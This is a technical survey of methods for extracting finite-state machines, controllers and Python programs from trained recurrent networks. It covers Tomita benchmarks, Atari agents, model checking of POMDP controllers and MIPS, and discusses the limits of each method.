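*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) extracts a machine from a sample of strings, without equivalence queries or a number of states chosen in advance. The method records the network's decision and hidden vector after every prefix, then builds a tree with one state for each prefix. For example, the strings 10 and 11 give four states, for the empty string, 1, 10 and 11.

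The tree simply memorises the sample, so it cannot accept any string that it does not contain. To make it generalise, the method merges two states if they meet both of these conditions:

- The network accepts both prefixes or rejects both.
- The cosine of the angle between the two hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number chosen by the researcher.

The merged state keeps the transitions of both, and at the end the method minimises the machine.

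In the every-second-signal network, the vectors after the inputs 10 and 100 are both (1, 0). Merging these states turns the step between them into a loop, so the machine can stay in the merged state through any number of 0s. The vector after the input 1 is (0, 1), at a right angle to (1, 0), so the merging rule keeps that state separate. The two states both represent "armed", and only minimisation combines them.

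It is better to set κ too small than too large, because minimisation can remove duplicate states but cannot separate states that were wrongly merged. For the language of repetitions of a fixed pair of symbols, with κ = 0.5 the method merged far too much and left a machine that accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the machine was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to two.

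Merrill and Tsilivis also give a theoretical reason for a very small κ. Training tends to push tanh units close to −1 or 1. If two different 100-dimensional vectors contain only −1s and 1s, their cosine similarity is at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps them apart. This argument doesn't apply to networks that store information in intermediate values.

The sample also has to contain enough strings to show how the states are connected. This is difficult when the inputs are sensor readings, because the same reading may never occur twice. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a method for very large or infinite sets of input symbols, including vectors of decimal numbers. Like state merging, the method is passive, meaning that it learns from data without choosing its own queries. It produces lattice automata, which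 are like finite-state machines except that a single transition can apply to a whole set of inputs.

### Tests on the Tomita languages

The usual benchmark for these methods is a set of seven regular languages that Tomita published in 1982. All of them use just two symbols:

| Language | Accepted strings | States in the smallest machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
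| 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s after it | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 5 |

The state counts include, where needed, a state for strings that have already broken the rule.

Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU network, with two layers of 100 units, on each of seven languages. Their L\* method extracted the correct machine from every network in under two seconds. They also tested random languages whose smallest machines had ten states and three symbols. On these, the machines extracted from GRU networks agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of strings of length 1,000. For LSTM networks with 500 units per layer, average agreement was about 93%.

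Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple recurrent networks of 100 tanh units on 100,000 strings of length 100 per language. They extracted machines from 300 strings of length 10 and tested them on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. In five runs with different samples, state merging always found the correct machine for languages 1 to 6. For language 7, it agreed with the network on 99.6% of strings on average and found the correct machine in three of the five runs. K-means with 20 clusters did equally well on the first six languages, but on language 7 it agreed with the network on 57% of strings, close to guessing.

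These results don't show whether L\* is better than state merging, because the networks differed and L\* could choose its own strings. The languages are also tiny, so a method that recovers a five-state machine for two symbols may still fail on a controller with cameras or many motors. The Tomita languages are still used despite this, and Slimi and colleagues began their 2025 evaluation with a comparison on them.

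Accuracy can also be misleading if a language contains few strings. Only 8 of the 613 training strings that Weiss and colleagues used for language 2 were in the language, so a machine that rejected everything would have been right on 98.7% of them. Marzouk warns more generally that the distribution from which researchers draw strings affects both what the network learns and how good an extraction appears. Researchers who report high fidelity should therefore state how often the network accepts test strings, or at least compare the machine with one that always gives the same answer.

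### Training beyond perfect accuracy

Merrill and Tsilivis found that continuing to train a network that already makes no errors can make extraction easier. Their networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two epochs, or passes through the training data. For language 6, the network was 100% accurate after both 2 and 20 epochs, but correct extraction required far fewer strings after 20. For languages 1 to 6, the merged machines also tended to have fewer states before minimisation as training continued, apart from some sudden spikes, apparently because different vectors for the same state had moved closer together.

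Van Rossem and Saxe offer an explanation. Suppose two strings should lead to the same outputs whatever input follows, but the network handles only one of them correctly. Because the output changes smoothly with the hidden vector, training can correct the other string by moving its vector towards that of the correctly handled string. In their parity experiment, all 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged had the same future outputs. They also predict that vectors merge only with enough training data and small enough initial weights, which matched their experiments.

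More training doesn't always help, though. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained networks with just two hidden units on Tomita's original, much smaller sets of examples. They tested whether a network's language was regular by extracting a machine at two grid resolutions, 200 × 200 and 500 × 500. As the grid gets finer, the machine should remain stable in size if the language is regular and keep growing if it isn't.

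After 200 epochs, their network for language 4 had learned its training examples, but the machine extracted from it grew from 2,052 states on the coarse grid to 7,248 on the fine one. At epoch 372, the network suddenly became regular, and the analysis produced the correct four-state machine. The network's weights had moved a distance of just 0.004 since the previous epoch. The network for language 6 had also become regular by epoch 600, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 were still not regular after 10,000 epochs.

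The small training sets may explain this difference, since many non-regular languages also fit a few examples. The practical lesson is to train on plentiful data, continue for a while after the network stops making errors, and then check whether the size of the extracted machine has stopped changing.

### Networks that output probabilities

A network that predicts the next symbol outputs probabilities, and a machine that only accepts or rejects would discard most of this information. Weighted automata keep it. In Marzouk's definition, the state of a weighted automaton is a vector q of n numbers, which starts at α. Each symbol σ has its own matrix A(σ), and reading the symbol replaces q with A(σ)q. After a string w₁w₂…wₘ, the output is

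βᵀ A(wₘ) … A(w₂) A(w₁) α

where β is a vector that turns the final state into a single number.

An ordinary finite-state machine is a special case in which q always has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For the every-second-signal controller, we can write "waiting" as (1, 0) and "armed" as (0, 1). The matrix for input 0 then leaves q unchanged, and the matrix for input 1 swaps its two entries. If the controller missed one signal in ten, the matrix for input 1 would have 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The state would be (0.1, 0.9) after one signal and (0.82, 0.18) after two. With β = (0, 1), the output is the probability that the controller is armed.

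Spectral learning, which Merrill and Tsilivis mention as an alternative to L\*, can extract such an automaton from a network. It uses a table like the observation table, with strings as rows and continuations as columns, but the entries are numbers such as probabilities. The rank of the complete table equals the number of entries that q needs. Spectral learning approximates a finite part of the table with a low-rank table and calculates the matrices from that.

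Weighted automata are easier to analyse than most recurrent networks because their updates are linear, but they can still be hard to read. With ten entries in q and three symbols, the matrices alone contain 300 numbers, and the entries of q need not be probabilities or have any obvious meaning. It is also hard to verify that an automaton matches the network, because Marzouk proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a weighted automaton and a ReLU network that outputs probabilities are equivalent.

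### Does the observer create the machine?

Soon after researchers began extracting machines by partitioning a network's states, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that these machines could be illusions. His first example is a chaotic network with three units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of its first unit. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points gave output A and others gave B. After 50 steps, they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. However finely we partition such a network's states, points that start in the same part of the partition eventually separate. The extracted machine's transitions then seem random, even though the network is deterministic.

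Kolen's second argument is that the partition can determine what kind of machine an observer finds. For example, an observer might record at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels of many speeds form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because the runs can be arbitrarily long. A machine with a stack, a memory that releases the most recent item first, could recognise it by comparing the two runs. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, there are three runs to compare, and a stack is no longer enough. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines whether a system counts as a finite-state machine.

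The chaos argument doesn't cover every network, because Casey showed that a network that reliably behaves like a finite-state machine can't be of this kind. According to Blair and Pollack, the theorem in Casey (1996), *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, implies that partitioning with a fine enough grid will recover the machine from any network that behaves like one robustly, meaning that small disturbances don't change its behaviour. Kolen's network isn't robust, since differences of at most 0.02 change its output within seven steps. The theorem doesn't give the required grid size in advance, or establish whether a given trained network is robust.

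Blair and Pollack's method answers much of the second argument, because it derives the partition from the network. It starts with two regions, the states that the network accepts and those it rejects. It then splits each region according to which region each input symbol sends its points to, and repeats this on the new regions. Blair and Pollack prove that if every region eventually has just one successor for each symbol, the machine matches the network on all strings. For the every-second-signal network, dividing the states by their outputs for 0 and 1 immediately separates "waiting" from "armed", and no further splits are needed. If an observer had grouped (0, 0) with (0, 1), this procedure would have split them, because only one of them acts on a signal.

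The proof requires exact regions, but Blair and Pollack had to approximate them with a grid, so they present their results as strong evidence of regularity rather than proof. They don't claim that the method is efficient for networks with many units. The method did find structure that clustering might have missed. In the network for language 5, the hidden states looked like scattered points with no obvious groups, but the fine grid gave a machine with seven states.

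L\* also reduces the observer's influence, because its states come from differences in behaviour. But the researcher still chooses the type of model, since L\* can only produce finite-state machines. For the balanced-parentheses networks, a machine for depth 8 may match nearly every test string and still obscure the simple rule that every opening parenthesis needs a closing one. Wiles, Blair and Bodén's *Representation Beyond Finite States* describes recurrent networks that learned to predict languages no finite-state machine can handle. Automata that process trees instead of strings may be a better target for nested structures. Researchers used them in 2021 to extract grammars from recurrent networks, and *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) continues in this direction.

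Another response is to make networks form discrete states during training. Das and Mozer did this with DOLCE, a recurrent network with a built-in clustering step that treats each hidden vector as a noisy version of one of a finite set of states and tries to recover that state. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* also changes the network and its training to make extraction easier, but uses the network only as a means of building accurate transducers, which are machines that turn one string into another. Kolen did not object to this use of extraction, because the machine doesn't need to describe how the network worked if the network is discarded afterwards, although an engineer who keeps using the network still has to establish that the two agree.

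## How small and how faithful are the machines extracted from trained agents?

The extraction methods described so far mostly assume a small set of input symbols, but an agent that plays a video game receives images. To turn such an agent into a finite-state machine, researchers have to sort both its hidden states and its observations into a finite number of categories.

### Quantised bottleneck insertion

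Koul and colleagues start from a trained recurrent network and force its internal signals through discrete codes. They do this with autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses a vector, and a decoder D, which tries to reconstruct the vector from the compressed version. In a quantised bottleneck network, a rounding step between the two turns every compressed number into −1, 0 or 1:

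b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

A bottleneck of B units therefore has at most 3^B codes. The method has six steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and its observation features, which are the numbers that its first layers compute from each image.
2. Train one quantised autoencoder to reconstruct the hidden states and another to reconstruct the features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that it works with the reconstructions instead of the original vectors.
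4. If the modified network performs worse, fine-tune it by training it to match the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run the modified network and record every transition between codes in a table.
6. Minimise the table, and merge observation codes that have the same effects.

The result is a Moore machine, with one action per state. Koul and colleagues call the modified network a Moore machine network.

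Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradients carry no information through it and training is difficult. Koul and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, a common workaround that skips the rounding step when calculating gradients. They also tried training networks with discrete memory from scratch, but could not get networks that played Atari games well.

### Tests with known answers

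To check the method, Koul and colleagues designed an environment that switches between four hidden modes, where the agent must choose the action that fits the current mode. In Amnesia, each observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the observations are useless, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent can track them by counting steps. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when the mode begins, so the agent needs both observations and memory.

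Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes on each version. In 11 of the 12 cases they recovered the smallest correct machine, with 4 states for Amnesia and 10 for the other two. The exception was Tracker with the smallest bottlenecks, where the modified network still scored 98% but its machine had 50 states after minimisation.

The Tomita languages gave a similar result. With 16 bottleneck units, the method found the correct machine for every language except the sixth. With 8 units, accuracy on language 5 fell to 96%, and the minimised machine had 115 states instead of 4. Minimisation preserves a network's mistakes, so a few errors can make the machine many times larger.

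### Six Atari games

Nobody knew the correct machines for the Atari games in advance. The networks received 80 × 80-pixel greyscale images and had 32 hidden units. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
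| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine achieves a perfect score with 3 states and 10 observation symbols. It has one state for each action, and each symbol leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent plays Pong without using memory. The Freeway and Bowling machines are open-loop controllers. They have only one observation symbol, so their actions don't depend on the screen. The Freeway machine always moves up, and the Bowling machine runs an opening sequence and then repeats a fixed loop.

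Scores fell by about half in Breakout and by between a fifth and two fifths in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the modified network never pressed it and ran out of time. Low average reconstruction error is a poor safeguard against such failures, because a moment that occurs once in a game hardly affects the average.

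### Which network does the machine describe?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so the machine may describe the altered network rather than the original. This doesn't matter for Freeway and Bowling, which needed no fine-tuning, and in Pong inserting the bottlenecks lowered the score by only one point. Breakout is more worrying because its score collapsed when the bottlenecks went in, and further training restored only about half of it. Its 8-state machine describes the weaker player that resulted.

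Equal scores also don't show that the modified network plays like the original, since two players can both win every point in Pong with different shots. Training the modified network to match the original's action probabilities should keep the two similar. But for Atari, Koul and colleagues report only scores, not how often the two networks choose the same action.

A network with discrete memory from the start would not have this problem. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) describes a version that trains the bottleneck together with the rest of the network, instead of adding it later or clustering the hidden states.

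### What minimisation hides

Two of the three researchers who developed the method later criticised the use of minimised machines for explanation. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argue that minimisation merges states with different meanings. In their minimised machine for Ms. Pac-Man, one state covers frames from the start of the game, from near its end, and from the middle both with and without a ghost nearby.

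Gaps in the recorded table probably contribute to this. A Pong machine with 380 states and 370 observation symbols has about 140,000 possible entries, and a game that plays out much the same way each time fills in very few of them. Koul and colleagues used a 1959 minimisation algorithm designed for incomplete tables, which can merge two states with the same action unless their recorded entries conflict.

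Suppose the every-second-signal controller received camera images, each with its own code. In a recorded run, the controller is in the "waiting" state when image A shows a signal, and in the "armed" state when image B shows the next one. Both states have the output "no action", and their rows have no codes in common. The algorithm can therefore merge them into one state, in which A leads to no action and B leads to an action. The resulting machine reproduces the run perfectly without memory, but it has lost the rule about every second signal.

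The three-state Pong machine could have arisen in the same way, so it is weak evidence that the network doesn't use memory. Gaps also seem to matter in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with random variation. One machine's average score fell from 205 to 147 after minimisation, which would have left its behaviour unchanged if its table had been complete.

Danesh and colleagues therefore start with the unminimised machine and simplify only how it is drawn:

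- A chain of states without branches becomes a single arrow labelled with its length.
- A loop that the agent passes through only once per visit becomes part of the chain.
- Parallel arrows between the same two states become one.
- Periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect become one arrow.

Only the decision points remain, the states from which the next state depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only 5 decision points. Minimisation can also introduce apparent decision points. Two Boxing machines had none before minimisation, but 19 and 14 afterwards.

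To find out what drives a decision, Danesh and colleagues compare two observations that lead to different branches. Their tool divides the whole difference between the observations' codes among the pixels. One Pong machine had a single decision point, where it entered one of three loops. It branched on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Because the tool highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, a viewer might easily conclude instead that the agent was choosing its shot by watching the ball.

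Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such branches were needed. They removed the least-used branch at a decision point, sent the machine down the most-used one instead, and kept the change if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games, this procedure eliminated every decision point without lowering the score, even for a Space Invaders machine that began with 102. The same was true of agents trained with a different algorithm, R2D2, some of which scored far higher.

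Most of the machines extracted from the original networks did branch on observations, so the networks were using the screen, but those branches were unnecessary for the score. Danesh and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always have the same results, so some fixed sequence of actions will work. In such a game the agent could choose its actions from either the frame or the time step, which may be why one analysis found a Pong player without memory and the other found one that didn't need observations.

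Observations mattered more in control tasks with random starting positions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pruned machine had 4 states and kept the perfect score of 500. It mostly alternates between pushing left and right, switching from left to right once the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Lunar Lander, however, pruning one machine removed only 11 of its 195 decision points, and Danesh and colleagues could not summarise how it worked.

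Danesh and colleagues also tried Atari games with randomness, where different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. They leave open whether the method is inadequate for such games or the networks really do store many separate action sequences and match each new observation to the nearest one.

The number of states also depends heavily on the individual network. Both Bowling networks scored 60, but the machines from the 2021 work had over 600 states and 500 observation symbols before minimisation, compared with at most 49 states and one symbol in the earlier work. A small machine is therefore weak evidence that the game is simple.

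### Machines that a model checker can test

If the extracted machine replaces the network as the controller, what matters is how well the machine performs, which can sometimes be calculated exactly.

This requires a finite model of the surroundings. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) lists the environment's states and gives the probability T(s' | s, a) that action a in state s leads to s'. The agent receives an observation z, which may be the same for several states. Let δ(a | n, z) be the probability that the controller chooses action a when its memory is in state n, and η(n' | n, z) the probability that its memory then moves to n'. The combined system goes from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s', n') with probability

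η(n' | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s' | s, a)

A system with fixed probabilities like these is a Markov chain. A program called a model checker can calculate its exact chance of reaching a goal, or its expected cost, by solving linear equations. For a recurrent network, researchers usually have to estimate these values by simulation.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, use the model checker's results to improve the controller. They insert a bottleneck only for the hidden state, because the observations in their problems are already discrete. If the extracted controller fails its specification, the checker identifies the critical pairs of environment state and memory state. They then measure how random the controller's choice of action is at these pairs, using the entropy of its action probabilities. High entropy suggests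 that the network never learned what to do there, so they give it more training data. Low entropy suggests that the controller has settled on an action but has too little memory, so they add a unit to the bottleneck.

In their small example, three possible starting states all look "blue", and the controller must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is zero, so the method adds memory. A controller with two memory states can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

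On a navigation task with 160,000 states, Carr and colleagues' method produced a controller with 9 memory states that avoided obstacles and reached its target with probability 0.98. Two conventional solvers, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, ran out of memory on a grid with 100 states. On small problems, though, the solvers were often much faster and found slightly better controllers. The paper reports results within 2% of the optimum, but its table shows costs about 10% higher than SolvePOMDP's on a 23-state maze and 9% higher on a 25-state grid.

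The guarantee applies only to the extracted controller and only if the model of the environment is correct. Finding a suitable controller is also not guaranteed, because the general problem is undecidable, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes.

Another criticism is that discretisation grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which limits the approach to small networks (*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The number of possible codes does grow this fast, and 64 three-valued units allow about 3 × 10³⁰. But the Pong network with a 64-unit bottleneck visited fewer than 400 of them, so the practical limit depends more on how varied the agent's experience is.

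### Lexpop

Lexpop, a newer system presented in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), avoids this kind of bottleneck. It first trains a recurrent network by trial and error in a fast simulator, without using the model to plan. It then records about a million steps of the network's observations and actions, extracts a controller from this record, and calculates the controller's exact value with the model checker Storm. The controllers can choose both their actions and their next memory state at random, with fixed probabilities.

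Lexpop offers two extraction methods. The first, Alergia, ignores the hidden vectors and merges two states when a statistical test finds no difference in the actions that follow. If the network's behaviour matches some finite controller, Alergia will find an equivalent one given unlimited data. However, the user can't easily control the controller's size.

The second method trains a new network, called SIG, to imitate the recorded actions. At each step, SIG has to squeeze its hidden state into a choice among a fixed number of memory states. A hard choice would block gradients, so during training SIG uses a softened one,

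y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

where p is a list of scores for the memory states, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. As τ falls during training, y gets closer to selecting a single state. Afterwards, Hudák and colleagues run SIG once for every combination of memory state and observation, and enter the resulting probabilities in a table. This avoids the straight-through estimator, whose gradients are biased, and lets the user set a maximum number of memory states.

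The table compares Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that uses the model directly. Each was given about 30 minutes. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are probabilities of reaching a goal. The Lexpop values are averages over ten runs, estimated by simulation for the network and calculated exactly for the controllers.

| Problem | States | Observations | SAYNT | Network | Alergia | SIG |
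|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
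| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Lexpop did clearly better than SAYNT on the five largest problems and clearly worse on rocks-16. Extraction usually reduced performance only slightly, especially with SIG. The SIG controllers all had 3 memory states, but this was the maximum Hudák and colleagues allowed, so it doesn't show how much memory the networks used. The Alergia controllers averaged between 4 and 20 states.

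Hudák and colleagues also tested Lexpop on families of up to 12,000 related environments, where a single controller has to do well in the worst one. RFPG, another model-based method, did better on the two smallest problems. On a large drone problem, Lexpop's controllers reached the goal with probability 0.59 in the worst case, compared with 0.01 for RFPG's, but RFPG was so slow on this problem that its controllers could have only one memory state.

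Extraction also had a limit on these harder tasks. On one obstacle-avoidance problem, the performance gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete memory from the imitating network, that network performed as well as the original, so the loss came from restricting the controller to ten memory states, not from poor imitation.

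The controller that Lexpop extracts is best regarded as a replacement for the network. Its value is known, but it may not show how the network works. Both extraction methods treat the network as a black box, so the controller's memory states need not correspond to anything in the network's hidden state. Hudák and colleagues also removed illegal actions from the network's choices before recording them, which slightly changed the network's performance.

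### Observation symbols without names

A controller with three memory states may still be hard to read. For evade-n17, a table with an entry for each combination of memory state and observation would have about 474,000 entries. The people who wrote that model defined its observations, but in the Atari machines an observation symbol is a learned code, or a group of codes, with no definition that a person could look up.

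In the camera version of the every-second-signal controller, for example, a perfectly extracted machine might move from "waiting" to "armed" on code 4 and stay in "waiting" on code 17. The reader would not know that code 4 means a signal, or whether a passing shadow could also produce it. To predict the controller's response to a new image, the reader would have to run the image-processing layers and the encoder, which are still a neural network. The new image might even produce a code that isn't in the table.

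Koul and colleagues left interpreting the Atari symbols to future work. Looking at example frames for a symbol helps only if the frames have something visible in common. Highlighting the important pixels can mislead, as it nearly did in Pong. CartPole was easier because its inputs are named physical quantities, so Danesh and colleagues could plot the symbols against velocity and angle and read off a threshold.

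Other work makes the states readable but leaves the inputs obscure. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a method that describes each abstract state in a sentence. In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), each state of the machine is itself a short readable program, and a neural network decides which program to run next. The researchers applied the method of Koul and colleagues to make these decisions more transparent, but the resulting transitions again depend on quantised observation codes. Shorter codes gave simpler machines that performed somewhat worse.

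*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns the symbols together with the machine, which tracks an agent's progress on a task. It does this without the number of states or symbols being known in advance. People do not have to define the symbols, but the training objective does not require the learned symbols to match concepts that people use.

This problem doesn't arise when the inputs are already symbols. The universal controller that Papazov and colleagues trained reads one of nine known characters at each step, so every column of its extracted table is already labeled with a character.

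## When can the extracted rule be written as code and proved correct?

If a controller's inputs already have a clear meaning, as digits do, formulas can sometimes replace its extracted table. A formula is usually shorter than a table and can cover more cases. For example, a controller that outputs the running total of its inputs needs a separate state for every possible total, so no finite table can describe it for unlimited input. The single line of code `total = total + x` describes it for input of any length. Code is also well suited to mathematical proof.

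### From weights to Python

MIPS, Michaud and colleagues' system, turns small recurrent networks into Python programs without human inspection. It trains the networks itself, so it can look for the simplest one that does the task. It ranks about 75 million combinations of layer depth, layer width and hidden-state size, and moves up the ranking until a network gets a whole test batch of 65,536 examples right. Then it searches back down for a smaller network that also succeeds. The resulting size can be informative. When the task was to repeat the input from k steps earlier, the search ended with k + 1 hidden numbers, one for each input the network has to hold.

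To find a simple basis for the trained network's hidden state, MIPS applies five normalisers, always in the same order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions, which makes the next step numerically more stable.
2. The Jordan normal form is a basis in which each hidden number depends on as few others as possible, usually only itself or itself and one neighbour.
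3. A Toeplitz transformation uses the remaining freedom to simplify how the input enters the update.
4. De-biasing takes constants that have no effect on later states out of the update and adjusts the output function to compensate.
5. Quantisation rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of an integer.

The first four are meant to leave the network's behaviour unchanged, but rounding can change it slightly.

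MIPS next looks for discrete values in the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. Which cluster stands for which pair of bits is unknown, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This search quickly becomes impractical as bits are added, because there are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four.

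To extract integers, MIPS looks for a lattice, a regular grid of points. Suppose a hidden number takes the values 0.9, 2.1 and 4.5. The differences are multiples of 1.2, so each value is 1.2k − 0.3, with k = 1, 2 and 4, and the program can store k instead. With several hidden numbers, the lattice is usually skewed, so MIPS uses the volumes of its cells instead of distances. Because trained networks are noisy, MIPS accepts approximate multiples and chooses the lattice that gives the shortest overall description of the data.

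The functions f and g are now tables of bits or integers, and MIPS searches for formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it starts with a formula that lists every case in which the output is 1, then looks for a shorter one. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it tests all formulas of up to six symbols, built from operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a loop over the inputs.

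### Two recovered programs

This is the core of the program that Michaud and colleagues obtained for binary addition, where c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The operator ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Variable a is the output digit and b is the carry, so this is the column addition taught in schools. Engineers call it a ripple-carry adder.

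The effect of normalisation is clearest in a program that outputs the sum of the last five inputs:

| | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a, b, c, d, e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

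The normalised program moves each input one place along a queue and adds up the queue. Hardly anyone could see the same rule in the other version, but it is easy to prove. When all inputs are 0, the variables keep their starting values and the output is 0. When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the output is 1 for five steps, and at the sixth step all variables are back at their starting values. The update consists only of weighted sums and constants, so the effects of separate inputs add up and the output is always the sum of the last five inputs. We can therefore prove what a program computes even when we can't see the rule in its code, although here we had to know which rule to prove.

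### What does 32 out of 62 mean?

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into another list. It solved 32, meaning that its program was 100% accurate. Their published table also gives the MIPS component that was responsible for each task, which shows where the method works:

| Kind of formula needed | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
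| Boolean (bits) | 14 | 10 |
| Other integer formulas | 28 | 5 |
| None that MIPS could be expected to find | 2 | 0 |

The total depends on which tasks were included. Twelve of the 32 successes are close variants of two tasks, summing the last few inputs and copying an earlier input. The networks were also tiny, and those for the solved tasks had at most seven hidden numbers.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways in which MIPS fails. In one, the hidden states nearly form a lattice, but noise or nonlinearity puts a wrong integer in a few entries of the table. This happened when the task was to compute the absolute value of the current number minus that of the previous one. A person could still guess the formula from the table, but MIPS needs one that fits the whole table. Michaud and colleagues think that training on a smaller range of numbers might help.

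MIPS also fails when a network stores information in continuous values, because there are no discrete states to find. Michaud and colleagues say this is why it failed on three tasks where the network must report the most frequent number so far. A version of MIPS that could recognise decimal variables might solve these tasks.

The benchmark also leaves out every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy. Michaud and colleagues reasonably did this to test extraction rather than training, but it means that 32 out of 62 is the success rate for perfectly learned tasks only. A network that controls a robot or plays a video game will rarely be perfect, and a network that is right 99% of the time may have no short program that matches it, because the program would have to reproduce the mistakes.

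The paper compares MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's most recent language model in January 2024. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and the comparison was unequal because GPT-4 Turbo was given one pair of ten-number lists and three attempts, while the networks behind MIPS trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues say that the benchmark can't show MIPS to be better than a language model. The lasting advantage of MIPS is that it extracts its code from a particular network, whereas a language model given only examples may write code that works in a completely different way from that network.

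### A proof about the program

Michaud and colleagues proved the binary adder correct by translating it by hand into the programming language Dafny. In Dafny, the programmer states what must be true before, during and after a computation, and an automatic prover checks these statements. The prover confirmed that the program gives the same results as ordinary addition of ten-bit numbers.

The paper describes this as a proof for any binary numbers, but the Dafny code requires both inputs to have exactly ten bits. The code also drops the final carry, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could have tested every pair, on the code or on the network itself.

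A proof becomes more valuable when it covers every length, and for this program it is short. Let S and T be the numbers formed by the first i digits of each input, and Y the number formed by the first i output digits. The claim is that

Y + 2ⁱb = S + T

Before the first step, everything is zero, so the claim is true. At each step, b + c + d equals the new a plus twice the new b. For example, if all three are 1, their sum is 3, so the program outputs 1 and carries 1. Multiplying the equation for each step by 2ⁱ shows that the claim still holds after that step, so by induction it holds after any number of steps.

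An equation like this, which every step preserves, is called an invariant. This one is easy to find because b has a recognisable meaning. However, the proof applies only to the Python program. The network's hidden states lie near the four cluster centres, not exactly on them, and the proof doesn't rule out that they drift away after thousands of digits.

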